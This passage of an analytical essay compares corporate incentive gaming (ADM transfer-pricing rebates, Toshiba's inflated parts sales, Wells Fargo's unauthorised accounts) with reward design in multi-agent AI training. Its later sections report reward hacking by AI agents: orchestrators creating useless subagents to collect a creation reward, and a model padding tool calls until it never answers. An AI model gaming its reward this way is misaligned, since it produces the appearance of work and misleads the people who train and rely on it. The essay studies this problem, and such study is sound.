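If dependence matters in practice, companies whose units depend more on each other should base managers' pay more on results beyond the manager's own unit. *Aggregate Performance Measures in Business Unit Manager Compensation* (Bushman, Indjejikian and colleagues, 1995) tested this with data on American companies' bonus plans, using sales between a company's segments as one sign of dependence. Where those sales were larger, business-unit managers' bonuses were based more on the results of a wider group or the whole company. Where the company's products were more varied, bonuses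 were based less on those wider results.

This supports the theory only as a description of what companies do. Sales between segments are also a narrow measure, because they leave out help that nobody pays for, such as the cleaners' work in the snowy department store.

Researchers who later extended this work found that companies used wider measures more when other divisions affected a manager's results. They found no significant link between the use of wider measures and how much the manager affected other divisions' results. This is surprising because managers whose choices affect other divisions, like the motor manager, are the ones who need a reason to help. Companies may be using wider measures mainly to protect managers from one another's mistakes.

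Some evidence suggests that matching pay to how much divisions depend on one another works. Franquesa Oller, in *Division managers' compensation in related diversified firms*, cites earlier studies in which companies whose divisions shared more did better if they relied more on group bonuses and on bonuses at a superior's discretion. Argyres, in *Technology strategy, governance structure and interdivisional coordination*, compared how IBM and General Motors dealt with divisions whose technologies had to fit together. Argyres argues that central control, though usually thought to weaken division managers' incentives, has benefits when the divisions have a lot to gain from agreeing on technical standards.

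Hofmann and van Lent (2015), in *Organizational Design and Control Choices*, classify dependence between units as a "slow moving" feature of a company. A factory can't easily rearrange its production to suit a bonus scheme. But the designer of an AI system can often reassign tasks among the agents in an afternoon, and so can choose how much they depend on one another as well as how to reward them.

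### Sears and its three dozen departments

The American retailer Sears is the best-known example of a company that gave separate scores to units that depended on each other. In early 2008, when it had over $50 billion in annual revenue and about 3,800 stores, Sears Holdings announced that it would split into operating units such as appliances and clothing, support units such as marketing, and units for its brands, website and property. Each would have its own leader, a group of senior executives to oversee it, and a separate profit and loss statement. The chairman, Edward Lampert, whose hedge fund was the largest shareholder, expected smaller teams to decide faster and take more responsibility for their results. According to The Week's *How vulture capitalists ate Sears*, almost three dozen departments had their own management teams and boards.

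The plan had some logic, because Sears had once had the opposite problem. *Sears' seven decades of self-destruction* (Colvin and Wahba, 2019) describes how, in the 1960s, the company averaged so many costs across its operations that managers could hardly tell where it was making or losing money.

The departments of a store share customers, staff and advertising. Sears Holdings' *Letter from the Chairman* (2011) acknowledged that appliances also "drive sales of other products and services", such as protection agreements and installation. If another unit records those sales, the appliance manager gets no credit for them.

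Mina Kimes interviewed former Sears executives for a 2013 Bloomberg Businessweek article and reported that the appliance unit had to pay the brands unit a fee to sell Kenmore, Sears's own brand. The appliance unit could therefore earn more on outside brands such as LG, and it gave them better places in the stores. This is the same problem as the battery division's. Putting the Kenmore name on one more washing machine costs Sears almost nothing, so a large fee discourages sales that would benefit the company as a whole.

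Sears used company results as well as unit scores to set bonuses, at least for its most senior people. For 2012, Sears Holdings based its executive officers' bonuses on company earnings, unit operating profit or a mix of the two. The chief executive's and finance chief's bonuses depended only on company earnings.

Sears filed for bankruptcy in October 2018, but it is hard to say how much the new structure contributed. According to Colvin and Wahba, the company's market value, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1965. They blame the decline on a series of badly chosen chief executives and an expensive move into financial services in the 1980s. Walmart had overtaken Sears by 1991.

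Lampert's other decisions may also have mattered more than the reorganization. Celarier's *Eddie Lampert Shattered Sears, Sullied His Reputation, and Lost Billions of Dollars* (2018) reports that Sears spent $5 billion buying back its own shares between 2005 and 2008, well over twice what it spent on buildings and equipment. Earnings had begun to slip by 2007, before the reorganization. A Sears spokesman told Axios that the company saw investment as more than capital spending (*The cannibal of Sears*, 2018).

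Sears was also operating in a recession. Sears Holdings' *Letter from the Chairman* (2009) lists retailers that collapsed in the same period, including Circuit City and Linens 'n Things. In 2010, Kmart, the company's discount chain, raised its adjusted earnings by nearly 40%, while adjusted earnings at the Sears stores fell. Lampert pointed out that Sears depended more on housing and consumer credit, though he also called its results "completely unacceptable".

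So the Kenmore fee is a believable example of a unit gaining at the company's expense, but we can't tell how much such conflicts cost Sears. To find out, we would need to compare Sears with a company that had the same stores and debts and went through the same recession, but used a different bonus scheme.

### Four agents with one number each

AI researchers can come much closer to that comparison, because they can train two copies of the same team with different rewards. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) did this in *s3* with teams of four copies of a small language model. The teams had no orchestrator, no roles and no fixed order of turns. An agent could message one teammate or all of them, but it couldn't see the others' reasoning.

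In the first task, each of four agents received a private number from 1 to 99. The team succeeded if at least one agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. An agent working alone would have to guess three of them, so the task is very close to the password example in the table, where nearly the whole result is surplus.

Under the team reward, every agent received

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team used}}{\text{tokens the team was allowed}}\right)$$

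where *S* is 1 if any agent was right and 0 otherwise. A successful team that used half its allowance therefore earned 0.875. Training worked as in GRPO, except that it compared eight attempts by whole teams and gave every token in a team the same advantage. Under the individual reward, an agent earned something only if its own list was right.

After 200 training updates, teams trained with the team reward succeeded 93% of the time, while teams trained with the individual reward succeeded 13% of the time. Both had started below 2%. A third version, which learned by imitating its own successful teams, reached 35%.

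The individual reward failed because an agent's number is useful only to its teammates. Late in training under this reward, agents that never sent their number were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. But teams with a silent member succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The individual reward includes the silent agent's gain but not the team's loss, while the team reward includes only the loss. Holmström's two partners each kept half of what they added, but under the individual reward these agents received nothing for helping their teammates.

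Often a teammate's message interrupted an agent's long first thought, and the agent dealt with its inbox and never sent its own number. Late in training, 54% of the agents interrupted this way stayed silent, compared with 16% of the others. The silent agents were not plotting to withhold information. They mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they planned to send their number. Their instructions also said that the whole team shared one reward, which was untrue in this version.

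Both versions had this flaw at the start. Under the team reward, the agents learned to send first and think later, which removed it. The median first thought shrank from over 700 words to 65, and by the end about 80% of the teams had settled on having each agent send one message to everybody. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received all four numbers. Under the individual reward, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own.

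Jha and colleagues also tested the trained models in larger teams, where each agent depends on more teammates. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent correctly, that agent gets all the others' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% in a team of sixteen. Models trained with the team reward outperformed those trained with the individual reward by 55 percentage points in teams of eight and 18 in teams of twelve, but every version struggled in teams of sixteen.

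### Four agents looking for an exit

In the second task, the agents searched a maze of 391 rooms, with the exit in one of 27 end rooms. Each agent explored its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one of them reached the exit. Under the individual reward, only that agent earned anything.

| Version | Number task | Exit task |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.6% | 84.9% |
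| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Team reward without messages | not tested | 70.3% |

Here the results of the two rewards differed by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the team reward being anywhere from about 5 points worse to about 3 points better.

The agents still affected one another a good deal, since teams that exchanged no messages had a success rate 19 points lower than teams that did. So dependence alone doesn't make separate scores harmful, but they do harm when a unit can help the others only in ways that don't improve its own score.

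Jha and colleagues explain the tie by arguing that any agent can find the exit by itself, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This explains why an agent would read messages, but not why it would send them. A useful report might lead a teammate to the exit first, and the sender would then earn nothing. An agent has a selfish reason to announce which branch it is exploring, because the others may then stay out of it, but it has no such reason to report that a branch is empty.

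The agents' earlier training may be the better explanation. Before the reward training, the exit teams had learned from scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced their branches and reported dead ends. Training with the individual reward only had to preserve these habits. In the number task, the agents had no demonstrations and had to learn to share from the reward itself. Jha and colleagues didn't train exit teams on an individual reward without demonstrations, so we can't tell whether such teams would have learned to cooperate. The exit task also used a larger model (1.7 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion).

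Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two tasks, small models and one training run for each version. They evaluated each trained model six times, which measures how much that model's results vary but not how much results would vary between training runs. The 81-point gap is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the tie in the exit task could more easily be one.

They recommend the team reward when a designer doesn't know how a problem is structured, because it did well in both tasks. That is reasonable advice for a team of four, but noise in a shared reward is a much bigger problem in a team of a hundred, and these experiments don't show whether the advice would still hold at that size.

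### An experiment that would settle more

In the number task, the parts depend on one another almost completely. Most real work lies between that task and the hotels and cement. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) has a wider range of tasks for an orchestrator and its subagents. In one, the team downloads a list of separate files, and in another it merges drafts about several papers into one survey article. The models tested were consistently worse at combining subagents' work than at dividing the task or handing out the pieces, which suggests that teams of agents have most trouble when the parts depend on one another. But *SwarmBench* compares models rather than ways of dividing reward, and downloading files differs from writing a survey in many ways besides dependence.

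A better experiment would vary the dependence within one long, realistic task. Suppose four agents have to write a research report from 40 sources. Each agent can open all 40 in the first version, 20 in the second, and 10 in the third, so it has to get more of what it needs from its teammates each time. For each version, researchers would train the same model with a team reward and with individual rewards, repeating each run several times from the same starting point. They would also have each agent write the report alone, to measure the surplus.

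A second comparison should keep the sources fixed and change who benefits from sharing. In one version, passing on a source would also improve the agent's own section, perhaps because the teammate sends back a summary. In the other, it would improve only the teammate's section.

If supporters of separate measures are right, individual rewards should do better when the surplus is small, because each agent's reward contains less noise from the others. The team reward should do better once the surplus is large enough, and the surplus needed should be smaller where helping a teammate doesn't improve the helper's own section. A designer needs to know this threshold, which probably depends on the number of agents in the team.

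## How do units in firms game their measures?

Managers sometimes deliberately raise a measure without raising the value it stands for, unlike the agents in the number task, which kept their numbers to themselves but weren't trying to exploit their reward. Managers have roughly four ways to do this: changing the price at which one unit sells to another, changing when they record a sale or a cost, moving income from one unit to another, and adding worthless items to a count. Regulators and company investigators have described some of these tricks in great detail, but there is much less evidence on how common gaming is and how much it costs.

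### Rebates for the growth segment

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), one of the world's largest food processing companies, has two segments that deal mainly in commodities such as soybeans and corn. In 2018 it formed a third, Nutrition, to make ingredients for food and animal feed, partly from commodities it buys from the other two. Investors tend to pay more for a dollar of profit from a business like Nutrition because they expect it to grow. Suppose they value each dollar of yearly profit at $18 in Nutrition and $10 in commodities (the figures are invented). If ADM moves $20 million of profit into Nutrition's accounts, the company looks worth $160 million more, though its total profit hasn't changed.

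ADM's own rules should have prevented this. Its accounting policy required segments to trade with each other at arm's-length prices, with each side acting in its own interest. ADM also told investors that it recorded these sales at roughly market prices. From January 2020 to July 2022, it repeatedly told them to expect Nutrition's operating profit to grow by 15% to 20% a year.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, found that executives had broken the pricing rule whenever Nutrition was in danger of missing its forecast. The SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026) describes four adjustments:

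| Year | Moved to Nutrition | Form | Reported profit growth | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.7 million | Rebates from the carbohydrate segment | 23% | not given |
| 2021 | $20.7 million | Lower price for soybean "white flake" | 20% | 17% |
| 2022 | $2.5 million | Rebate on past fertilizer sales | 7% | 5% (without both 2022 adjustments) |
| 2022 | $6.6 million | Lower price for past white flake sales | | |

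In 2019, Ray Young, then ADM's chief financial officer, asked the carbohydrate segment for about $5 million. A finance employee in the segment devised rebates totaling nearly that amount and supplied reasons for them. No sales agreement mentioned such rebates, and they lowered the price of one product below its cost. The carbohydrate segment's executives joked that the Nutrition segment now owed them golf, a steak dinner and a bottle of wine. The SEC found Young negligent.

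The 2021 adjustment began when the price of white flake, a processed soybean product that Nutrition buys from the oilseeds segment, jumped in late 2020. The price follows the market price of soybean meal. Some executives suggested lowering Nutrition's growth forecast. Nutrition's leaders instead arranged a rebate large enough to avoid lowering it, and looked for a justification. They considered calling it a volume discount. Vince Macciocchi, Nutrition's president, disliked the word "rebate" because it sounded like a gift from the other segment, and preferred "risk sharing".

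Two businesses can sensibly share the risk of a price rise, but only if they agree to it before they know which way the price will move. In its lawsuit against Vikram Luthar, then Nutrition's finance chief and later ADM's, the SEC (2026) alleges that in December 2020 Nutrition expected to miss its goal by about $5 million and planned to ask for $5 million to $8 million. By the end of January, the expected shortfall was more than $20 million, and Luthar had raised the request to match. Finance staff proposed terms closer to those outside customers got, which would have compensated Nutrition gradually over 2021 and 2022. Luthar allegedly rejected them because Nutrition would still have missed its 2021 target.

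White flake had become more expensive, and Nutrition's results would have reflected this if it had paid the market price. Nutrition had already agreed prices with its own customers, so the rebate probably changed few decisions about what to make or sell. But it removed bad news from the results that investors would have wanted to know.

The rebate also made the following year's target harder to reach. In October 2022, Nutrition's managers expected a profit of $770 million, $20 million less than the $790 million they needed for 15% growth. That target implies a 2021 profit of about $690 million, which included the $20.7 million rebate. Without the rebate, 15% growth would have required only about $770 million, so the rebate accounted for roughly the whole shortfall. Nutrition's results then got worse, and the two adjustments that December only made a large miss look slightly smaller.

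### Why the seller didn't defend the price

An arm's-length price is trustworthy because the seller loses whatever the buyer gains. ADM weakened that protection when it made Nutrition's profit growth one of the targets in its 2020 and 2021 bonus and share plans, including those for executives of the segments that sold to Nutrition. While the two sides were discussing white flake, Macciocchi told Luthar that these plans made an executive in the oilseeds segment "severely motivated" to help.

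The size of the segments probably mattered too. Nutrition was the smallest of the three. A transfer of $20.7 million was about 3% of its yearly profit and decided whether it reached its target. The same amount would have been a smaller share of a larger segment's profit. An executive whose bonus depended on both results could easily gain more from Nutrition's success than from defending the price of white flake.

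ADM tied everyone's pay partly to the result of one unit, Nutrition, whereas supporters of a shared reward recommend tying it to the whole company's result. A transfer between segments leaves ADM's total profit unchanged, so a bonus that depends only on the total gives neither segment a reason to make one. By October 2022, ADM's leaders cared more about Nutrition's score than the company's. The company had already beaten its forecast for the fourth quarter, and Young relayed another executive's request to help Nutrition, adding "Not concerned about overall ADM for Q4."

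Pay can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2019 rebates came before the new bonus plans. In a separate suit by investors, the judge wrote that ADM had changed its pay structure two years after the false accounting began, according to *Bloomberg Law*, a page from the investors' lawyers, Robbins Geller. *Fed Judge Denies ADM Dismissal Motions* (Neeley, 2025) reports that the judge let the case proceed in March 2025. That ruling did not decide whether the claims were true. The SEC offers another reason for the sellers' behaviour, alleging that people in the selling segments knew senior management would think better of them if they helped Nutrition, even at their own segment's expense.

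The sellers eventually objected. In 2022, one executive in the oilseeds segment told Macciocchi that "the charitable bank is closed", and Macciocchi argued that Nutrition should accept its own results. An executive whose approval was needed initially refused to make any changes that applied to past sales. ADM made both adjustments anyway.

The four adjustments came to $34.5 million and added nothing to ADM's total profit. When ADM announced in January 2024 that it was investigating Nutrition's accounts, its share price fell 24% on the next trading day. Investors didn't yet know how much profit had moved, and ADM had also withdrawn its forecast for Nutrition, so the fall reflects doubt about the whole segment as well as the adjustments.

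ADM agreed in January 2026 to pay a $40 million penalty. The company, Macciocchi and Young settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The Justice Department closed its investigation without bringing criminal charges, according to Reuters' *ADM to pay $40 million in U.S. SEC settlement, avoids criminal charges* (2026).

Luthar denied the central allegations in an answer filed on March 27, 2026, and claimed to have relied on accountants and auditors inside and outside ADM, CFO Dive reports. Luthar's lawyer has called the charges "meritless" and says ADM's internal investigation found no improper conduct by Luthar, according to Farm Policy News' *ADM Settles Accounting Probe, Tyson Settles Price Fixing Claims* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the charges yet.

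### Toshiba's expensive computer parts

ADM's adjustments cancelled out in the company-wide total, but Toshiba inflated its total as well. In July 2015, Toshiba's chief executive resigned after independent investigators found that the company had overstated its operating profit by 151.8 billion yen over several years. Smith (2015), in *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal*, reports that the investigators also found the chief executive had known about the overstatement.

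One of Toshiba's methods involved the outside manufacturers that assembled its personal computers. Toshiba sold them key parts and bought back the finished machines. According to the nippon.com article *Corporate Governance*, it charged them an inflated "masking price" for the parts so that competitors wouldn't learn what it had paid. The manufacturers didn't lose money, because Toshiba's price for the finished computers included the inflated price of the parts.

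This is harmless if every part comes back inside a computer during the same accounting period. In an invented example, Toshiba buys a set of parts for $20 and sells it to a manufacturer for $100. The manufacturer adds $50 for assembly, so Toshiba buys the finished computer for $150, then sells it to a customer for $90. Toshiba books a gain of $80 on the parts and a loss of $60 on the computer, which add up to the true profit of $20.

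Now suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 computers a quarter but Toshiba sells it more parts than it needs. Toshiba books the gain on the extra parts immediately but books the matching loss only when the computers come back.

| Quarter | Sets of parts sold | Surplus sets at the manufacturer | Reported profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 500 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
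| 3 | 0 | 0 | −$60,000 | $20,000 |

The reported profits for the three quarters add up to the correct total of $60,000. But Toshiba can't undo this practice without reporting a terrible quarter. To keep reporting $60,000 a quarter while earning $20,000, it would have to push another 500 surplus sets onto the manufacturer every quarter. Even to report its true profit from the third quarter on, it would have to leave the 1,000 surplus sets with the manufacturer. A manager who expects to change jobs before the terrible quarter may not worry much about this.

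The trick depends on the manufacturers being separate companies. Toshiba treated the parts it delivered to them as a source of profit, although it was going to buy the same parts back. When accountants combine the results of a company's own units, they remove the profits the units made by selling to one another, so a sale of parts from one Toshiba division to another would have added nothing to Toshiba's total profit until a customer bought the computer. Toshiba also raised the prices of products it sold to its affiliates abroad, and put off recording some costs, such as advertising, until the next quarter.

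### Discounts at the end of the quarter

Salespeople can change the timing of their results without falsifying anything. In a 2014 study, Ian Larkin measured the cost of this at a leading business software vendor. The vendor paid an accelerating commission, so the more a salesperson sold in one quarter, the higher the percentage they earned on further sales.

In an invented version of such a scheme, the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million this quarter has nearly agreed a $400,000 deal with another customer. If the customer signs next quarter, the deal will be the salesperson's first of that quarter and earn them $20,000. If a 20% discount persuades the customer to sign now, the deal brings in $320,000 and the salesperson earns $48,000. The vendor loses $80,000 of revenue and pays $28,000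 more in commission.

Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices on deals that closed in quarters when the commission scheme gave them a reason to hurry than on other deals. He estimated that this mispricing cost the software vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. His checks indicated that differences in discounts that software companies give for good commercial reasons didn't explain the pattern.

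In a study published in 2004, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found similar timing among agencies that trained unemployed and low-paid people under the US Job Training Partnership Act. The agencies' yearly awards depended partly on the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally closed their cases. An agency could wait up to about 90 days after training ended to close a case, so it could choose the day, and sometimes the year, in which a trainee counted.

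Suppose an agency needs 60% of the trainees whose cases it closes in a year to have jobs in order to get an award (the figures are invented). It has closed 100 cases, 65 of them for people with jobs, and has 8 trainees left, all without work. If it closes those 8 cases before the year ends, its score falls to 65 out of 108, or just over 60%, so it still gets the award and begins the next year without them. But if only 60 of the first 100 trainees had jobs, closing the 8 cases would lower the score to 56%, so the agency would do better to hold them over to the next year.

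Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports to increase their awards. This gaming made the statistics misleading, and the researchers also found evidence that it harmed trainees by making their training less effective.

The salespeople and the agencies were responding to a step in the reward, a point where one more sale or one fewer unemployed trainee is worth much more than usual. ADM's growth target created the same kind of step, as did the 15-minute definition of a late flight that tempted Continental's crews. People have much less reason to shift results between periods when the reward rises at a steady rate with the result and carries over from one period to the next.

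### Two million accounts nobody asked for

The Community Bank, the branch business of the American bank Wells Fargo, judged employees by how many products they sold, including current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Its sales goals usually rose considerably each year. Under pressure to meet them, thousands of workers opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In 2016 the bank paid regulators $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices.

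The bank's independent directors then hired a law firm, which carried out 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blames the sales goals and how managers enforced them. Senior managers in Los Angeles and Arizona were known for extreme pressure, and some called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Some managers explicitly encouraged staff to sell people products they didn't need.

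The most useful evidence is the share of new current and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, so the proportion of empty accounts more than doubled while the goals were getting harder to meet. After the bank moderated the goals and paid more attention to sales practices, the share rose again and was above 95% by 2016. An empty account isn't proof of misconduct, because some customers leave accounts empty for their own reasons. The rate of empty accounts also excludes any unwanted account that an employee filled with the customer's own money. Still, the rate changed as we would expect if pressure was producing worthless accounts. So did the number of accusations and dismissals, which rose from 2007 and peaked at the end of 2013.

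Some regional leaders had complained that the goals were leading staff to sell products customers neither needed nor used. The Community Bank's senior managers tolerated low-quality accounts because they feared that stricter rules would also reduce sales of products that customers did use. They blamed the misconduct on bad employees and dismissed about 5,300 people. The board learned that number only from the settlements in September 2016.

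Wells Fargo employees who broke the rules blamed the pressure to sell most often, and their bonuses less often. Some feared being fired if they missed their goals. A company may therefore not reduce gaming much if it stops paying for a measure but keeps criticizing people who score badly on it. Wells Fargo dropped product sales goals in its branches, and in January 2017 it introduced an incentive plan focused on customer service.

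The case also shows a weakness of scoring each unit separately and then leaving it alone. Wells Fargo told its business leaders to "run it like you own it", and the central risk and legal staff largely deferred to them. The Community Bank's managers benefited from higher sales figures, while the other businesses that shared the bank's name suffered much of the damage to its reputation.

### What would have exposed each trick

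Each way of gaming leaves different traces, so a head office needs a different check for each.

| What people change | Example | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | White flake at ADM | Compare the price with what outside customers paid at the time |
| Timing | Software discounts, job-training cases | Compare results just before and just after the deadline |
| Boundary between units | Surplus parts at Toshiba's manufacturers | Combine the accounts of both sides |
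| Count | Empty accounts at Wells Fargo | Take a sample of the items and see whether anyone uses them |

Real cases often combine several of these methods. At Toshiba, the masking price determined how much profit each set of parts produced, the boundary with the manufacturers made it possible to book that profit, and the end of the quarter determined when it was booked. ADM's $2.5 million rebate also crossed a boundary. According to the SEC, the carbohydrate segment gave Nutrition part of the extra money it had earned from selling a by-product, though no contract required this.

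People can also respond to a boundary between units by changing what they do, as Sears's appliance unit reportedly did when it favoured outside brands to avoid paying a fee to the brands unit. This is harder to catch because the books are accurate. A count can be a good measure when each item matters to the company, as with Tektronix's part numbers. But an account that nobody uses is worth nothing to the bank, however carefully the bank counts it.

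Paperwork is a poor check on this kind of gaming. Young told the employee who prepared the 2019 rebates to document them carefully. ADM's documents recorded reasons for the adjustments but included no evidence that an outside customer would have got the same terms. A test against outside sales would have been much harder to pass. ADM has since written clearer pricing guidelines and has introduced and tested new controls on prices between segments.

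The person doing the check also has to be able to refuse. The SEC alleges that ADM's controller, the executive who oversaw its accounts, rejected retroactive transfers in September 2022 but approved one about two months later, after a series of angry calls from Luthar.

### The cases nobody caught

We know about ADM, Toshiba and Wells Fargo because people outside the units asked questions. The SEC alleges that ADM began its internal investigation after it learned of the SEC's inquiry in June 2023. *Impact of Toshiba’s Fraudulent Accounting* reports that a Japanese regulator was already looking into Toshiba's infrastructure business when the company admitted to improper accounting, which then turned up in its television, semiconductor and computer divisions. At Wells Fargo, the number of accusations peaked in the quarter when a newspaper reported on sales practices in Los Angeles.

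This makes it impossible to estimate how common gaming is by counting scandals. If investigators uncover 10 cases, the true total may be 20 or 1,000, depending on whether half of all cases come to light or only one in a hundred. The cases that come to light are also unlikely to be typical. They tend to involve large listed companies, which regulators watch closely, and people who wrote down what they were doing. If two divisions of a private company quietly agree on a generous transfer price, there are no outside investors to mislead, and the company may never find out.

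Studies of ordinary records are a better guide because they don't depend on a scandal coming to light. Larkin looked at the prices of deals in general, and Courty and Marschke looked at routine case records. But Larkin studied a single software vendor, and his estimate of 6% to 8% shouldn't be applied to companies with different commission schemes. A statistical pattern can also have an innocent cause. For instance, customers who know that discounts are larger at the end of a quarter may wait for them, so the salesperson isn't the only one choosing the date.

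### Is a gamed measure still worth using?

Defenders of performance measures can accept these cases and still argue that the measures are worth having. They can say that motivating people inevitably leads to some gaming, and that a company should weigh that gaming against what it would lose without the measure. Wells Fargo's own directors held that sales goals are not necessarily harmful.

If gaming costs the software vendor 7% of the revenue it would otherwise get, the commission scheme breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the commissions, when it makes salespeople bring in 7.5% more business than they would on a fixed salary. Many sales managers would expect more than that. Larkin's study doesn't measure this benefit, so it doesn't show that the vendor would have been better off without commissions. The vendor could also have kept the commissions and removed the acceleration. A steady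 8% on every sale would still reward selling, but it would give salespeople no reason to discount a deal just to move it from one quarter to another.

Continental's bonus is probably the best example for the defence, because it seems to have improved the airline's performance even though some crews reported false arrival times. At ADM, too, the segment accounts remained fairly informative even after executives had adjusted them. An investor who believed Nutrition's profit grew by 20% in 2021 was wrong by three percentage points. The figure badly misled investors only about whether Nutrition had reached its target, on which pay at ADM depended.

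Wells Fargo is harder to judge, because its managers may have been right to fear that stricter rules would cost them useful accounts. For example, a branch with high goals might open 100 accounts, of which customers use 78, while with lower goals it might open 75, of which customers use 71 (invented figures in line with the funding rates). Lower goals would then raise the share of accounts in use from 78% to 95% but leave the bank with 7 fewer useful accounts. The published rates don't show whether anything like this happened. Even if it did, the high goals would have been better for the bank only if the 7 extra useful accounts were worth more than the harm from 18 more unused ones, some of which employees had opened without the customer's consent. Branch managers had no reason to make that comparison, because their branches got the same sales credit whether or not customers used the accounts.

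## Do AI agents game divided rewards in the same ways?

Wells Fargo's branches got credit for every account they opened, and customers left many of those accounts empty. An AI agent rewarded for a count can similarly pad it with worthless items, which researchers call reward hacking. Of the four methods managers used, padding a count is by far the best documented in AI agents. There is also some evidence of models moving the boundary between scored parts. Few AI agents pay one another for work, so researchers have had little chance to see anything like ADM's rebates between segments.

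### Paying an orchestrator to create subagents

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to lead up to 100 subagents. An orchestrator in training easily falls into doing all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To get it to try delegating, Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. But according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), such a reward invites "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Moonshot therefore added a third reward for subtasks that the subagents finish:

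$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the reward for the result of the whole task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ the reward for creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ the reward for the share of subtasks finished. Moonshot reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training.

An example with invented figures shows what each term does. The orchestrator earns 1 for a right answer, 0.02 for each subagent it creates, and 0.2 if all the subtasks are finished. It gets 60% of answers right by itself. Three useful subagents raise this to 70%, while three useless ones leave it at 60%.

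| What the orchestrator does | Result and creation rewarded | All three rewarded | Only the result rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates 3 useful subagents, which all finish | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Creates 10 with vague tasks, which never finish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Creates 10 with trivial tasks, which all finish | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With the creation reward alone, the orchestrator earns more for creating ten aimless subagents than three useful ones. The finish reward corrects this, but the orchestrator can then earn even more by assigning ten tasks so easy that no subagent could fail them. This second strategy is an inference from the formula, and Moonshot doesn't report that it happened. If a subtask counts as finished whenever a subagent submits anything, the tasks wouldn't even need to be easy.

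Reducing the weights to zero removes the incentive, as the last column shows, but the learned behavior may remain. An orchestrator that creates three useful subagents and seven useless ones also earns 0.70 at the end of training, so the final reward gives it no reason to stop creating the useless ones.

### Frozen subagents and critical steps

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the subagents, which were copies of earlier versions of the model. One reason was credit assignment, since whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. The other was that training everything together tends to be unstable. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator can treat their replies like the output of any other tool. Freezing the subagents also keeps them from learning to game a measure of their own work, but it prevents them from learning to return what this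 orchestrator needs.

Moonshot limited the length of each run in critical steps, which count only the steps taken by the orchestrator and by the slowest subagent in each stage. Suppose a run has three stages, and the orchestrator takes one step in each. In the first, it creates subagents that take 4, 6 and 10 steps. In the second, it creates two that take 3 and 5, and in the third it writes the answer alone. The run has (1 + 10) + (1 + 5) + 1 = 18 critical steps, although the agents took 31 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the 10-step job into two jobs of 5 steps, the first stage falls from 11 critical steps to 7, and the run from 18 to 14.

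Kimi points out in its announcement that creating more subtasks helps under this measure only if it shortens the longest path. But the measure doesn't penalize extra subtasks that leave the path's length unchanged. For example, five extra subagents that each take one step in the first stage would leave the total at 18. A leftover habit of creating useless subagents could therefore persist.

The system clearly gained from its subagents. On a test of collecting many facts from the web, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it worked up to 4.5 times faster. But Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule on which it reduced the weights, or enough detail to reproduce the training. We also can't tell how much spurious parallelism there was, or how well the finish reward suppressed it, because we have no version trained without the extra rewards for comparison.

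In an outside test, Gao and colleagues compared ten models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. On the web-search task, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.05 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.67. We would expect roughly these results if Kimi K2.5's habit of creating subagents had outlasted the reward for it. But they could have other causes, since Gao and colleagues used their own software and drew the subagents from a pool that included other companies' models.

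### Too many tool calls, or none

The clearest numbers on gaming come from rewards for tool calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as a molecular weight calculator. Each question came with a reference list of the calls needed, and the lists averaged 3.15 calls. In one version, the reward was the share of the listed calls that the model made. In another, calls outside the list also lowered the reward.

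| After training | Only needed calls counted | Extra calls penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls repeating an earlier tool | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Needed tools that the model called | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended without an answer | 97.0% | 0% |

The first model did what its reward encouraged and called almost everything. It covered nearly every item on the list but used up its allowance before it could answer. The second reward corrects this by combining the share of needed calls that the model made with the share of its calls that were needed. If a question needs 3 calls and the model makes those 3 plus 15 others, the first share is 1 but the second is only a sixth, and the combined score is about 0.29.

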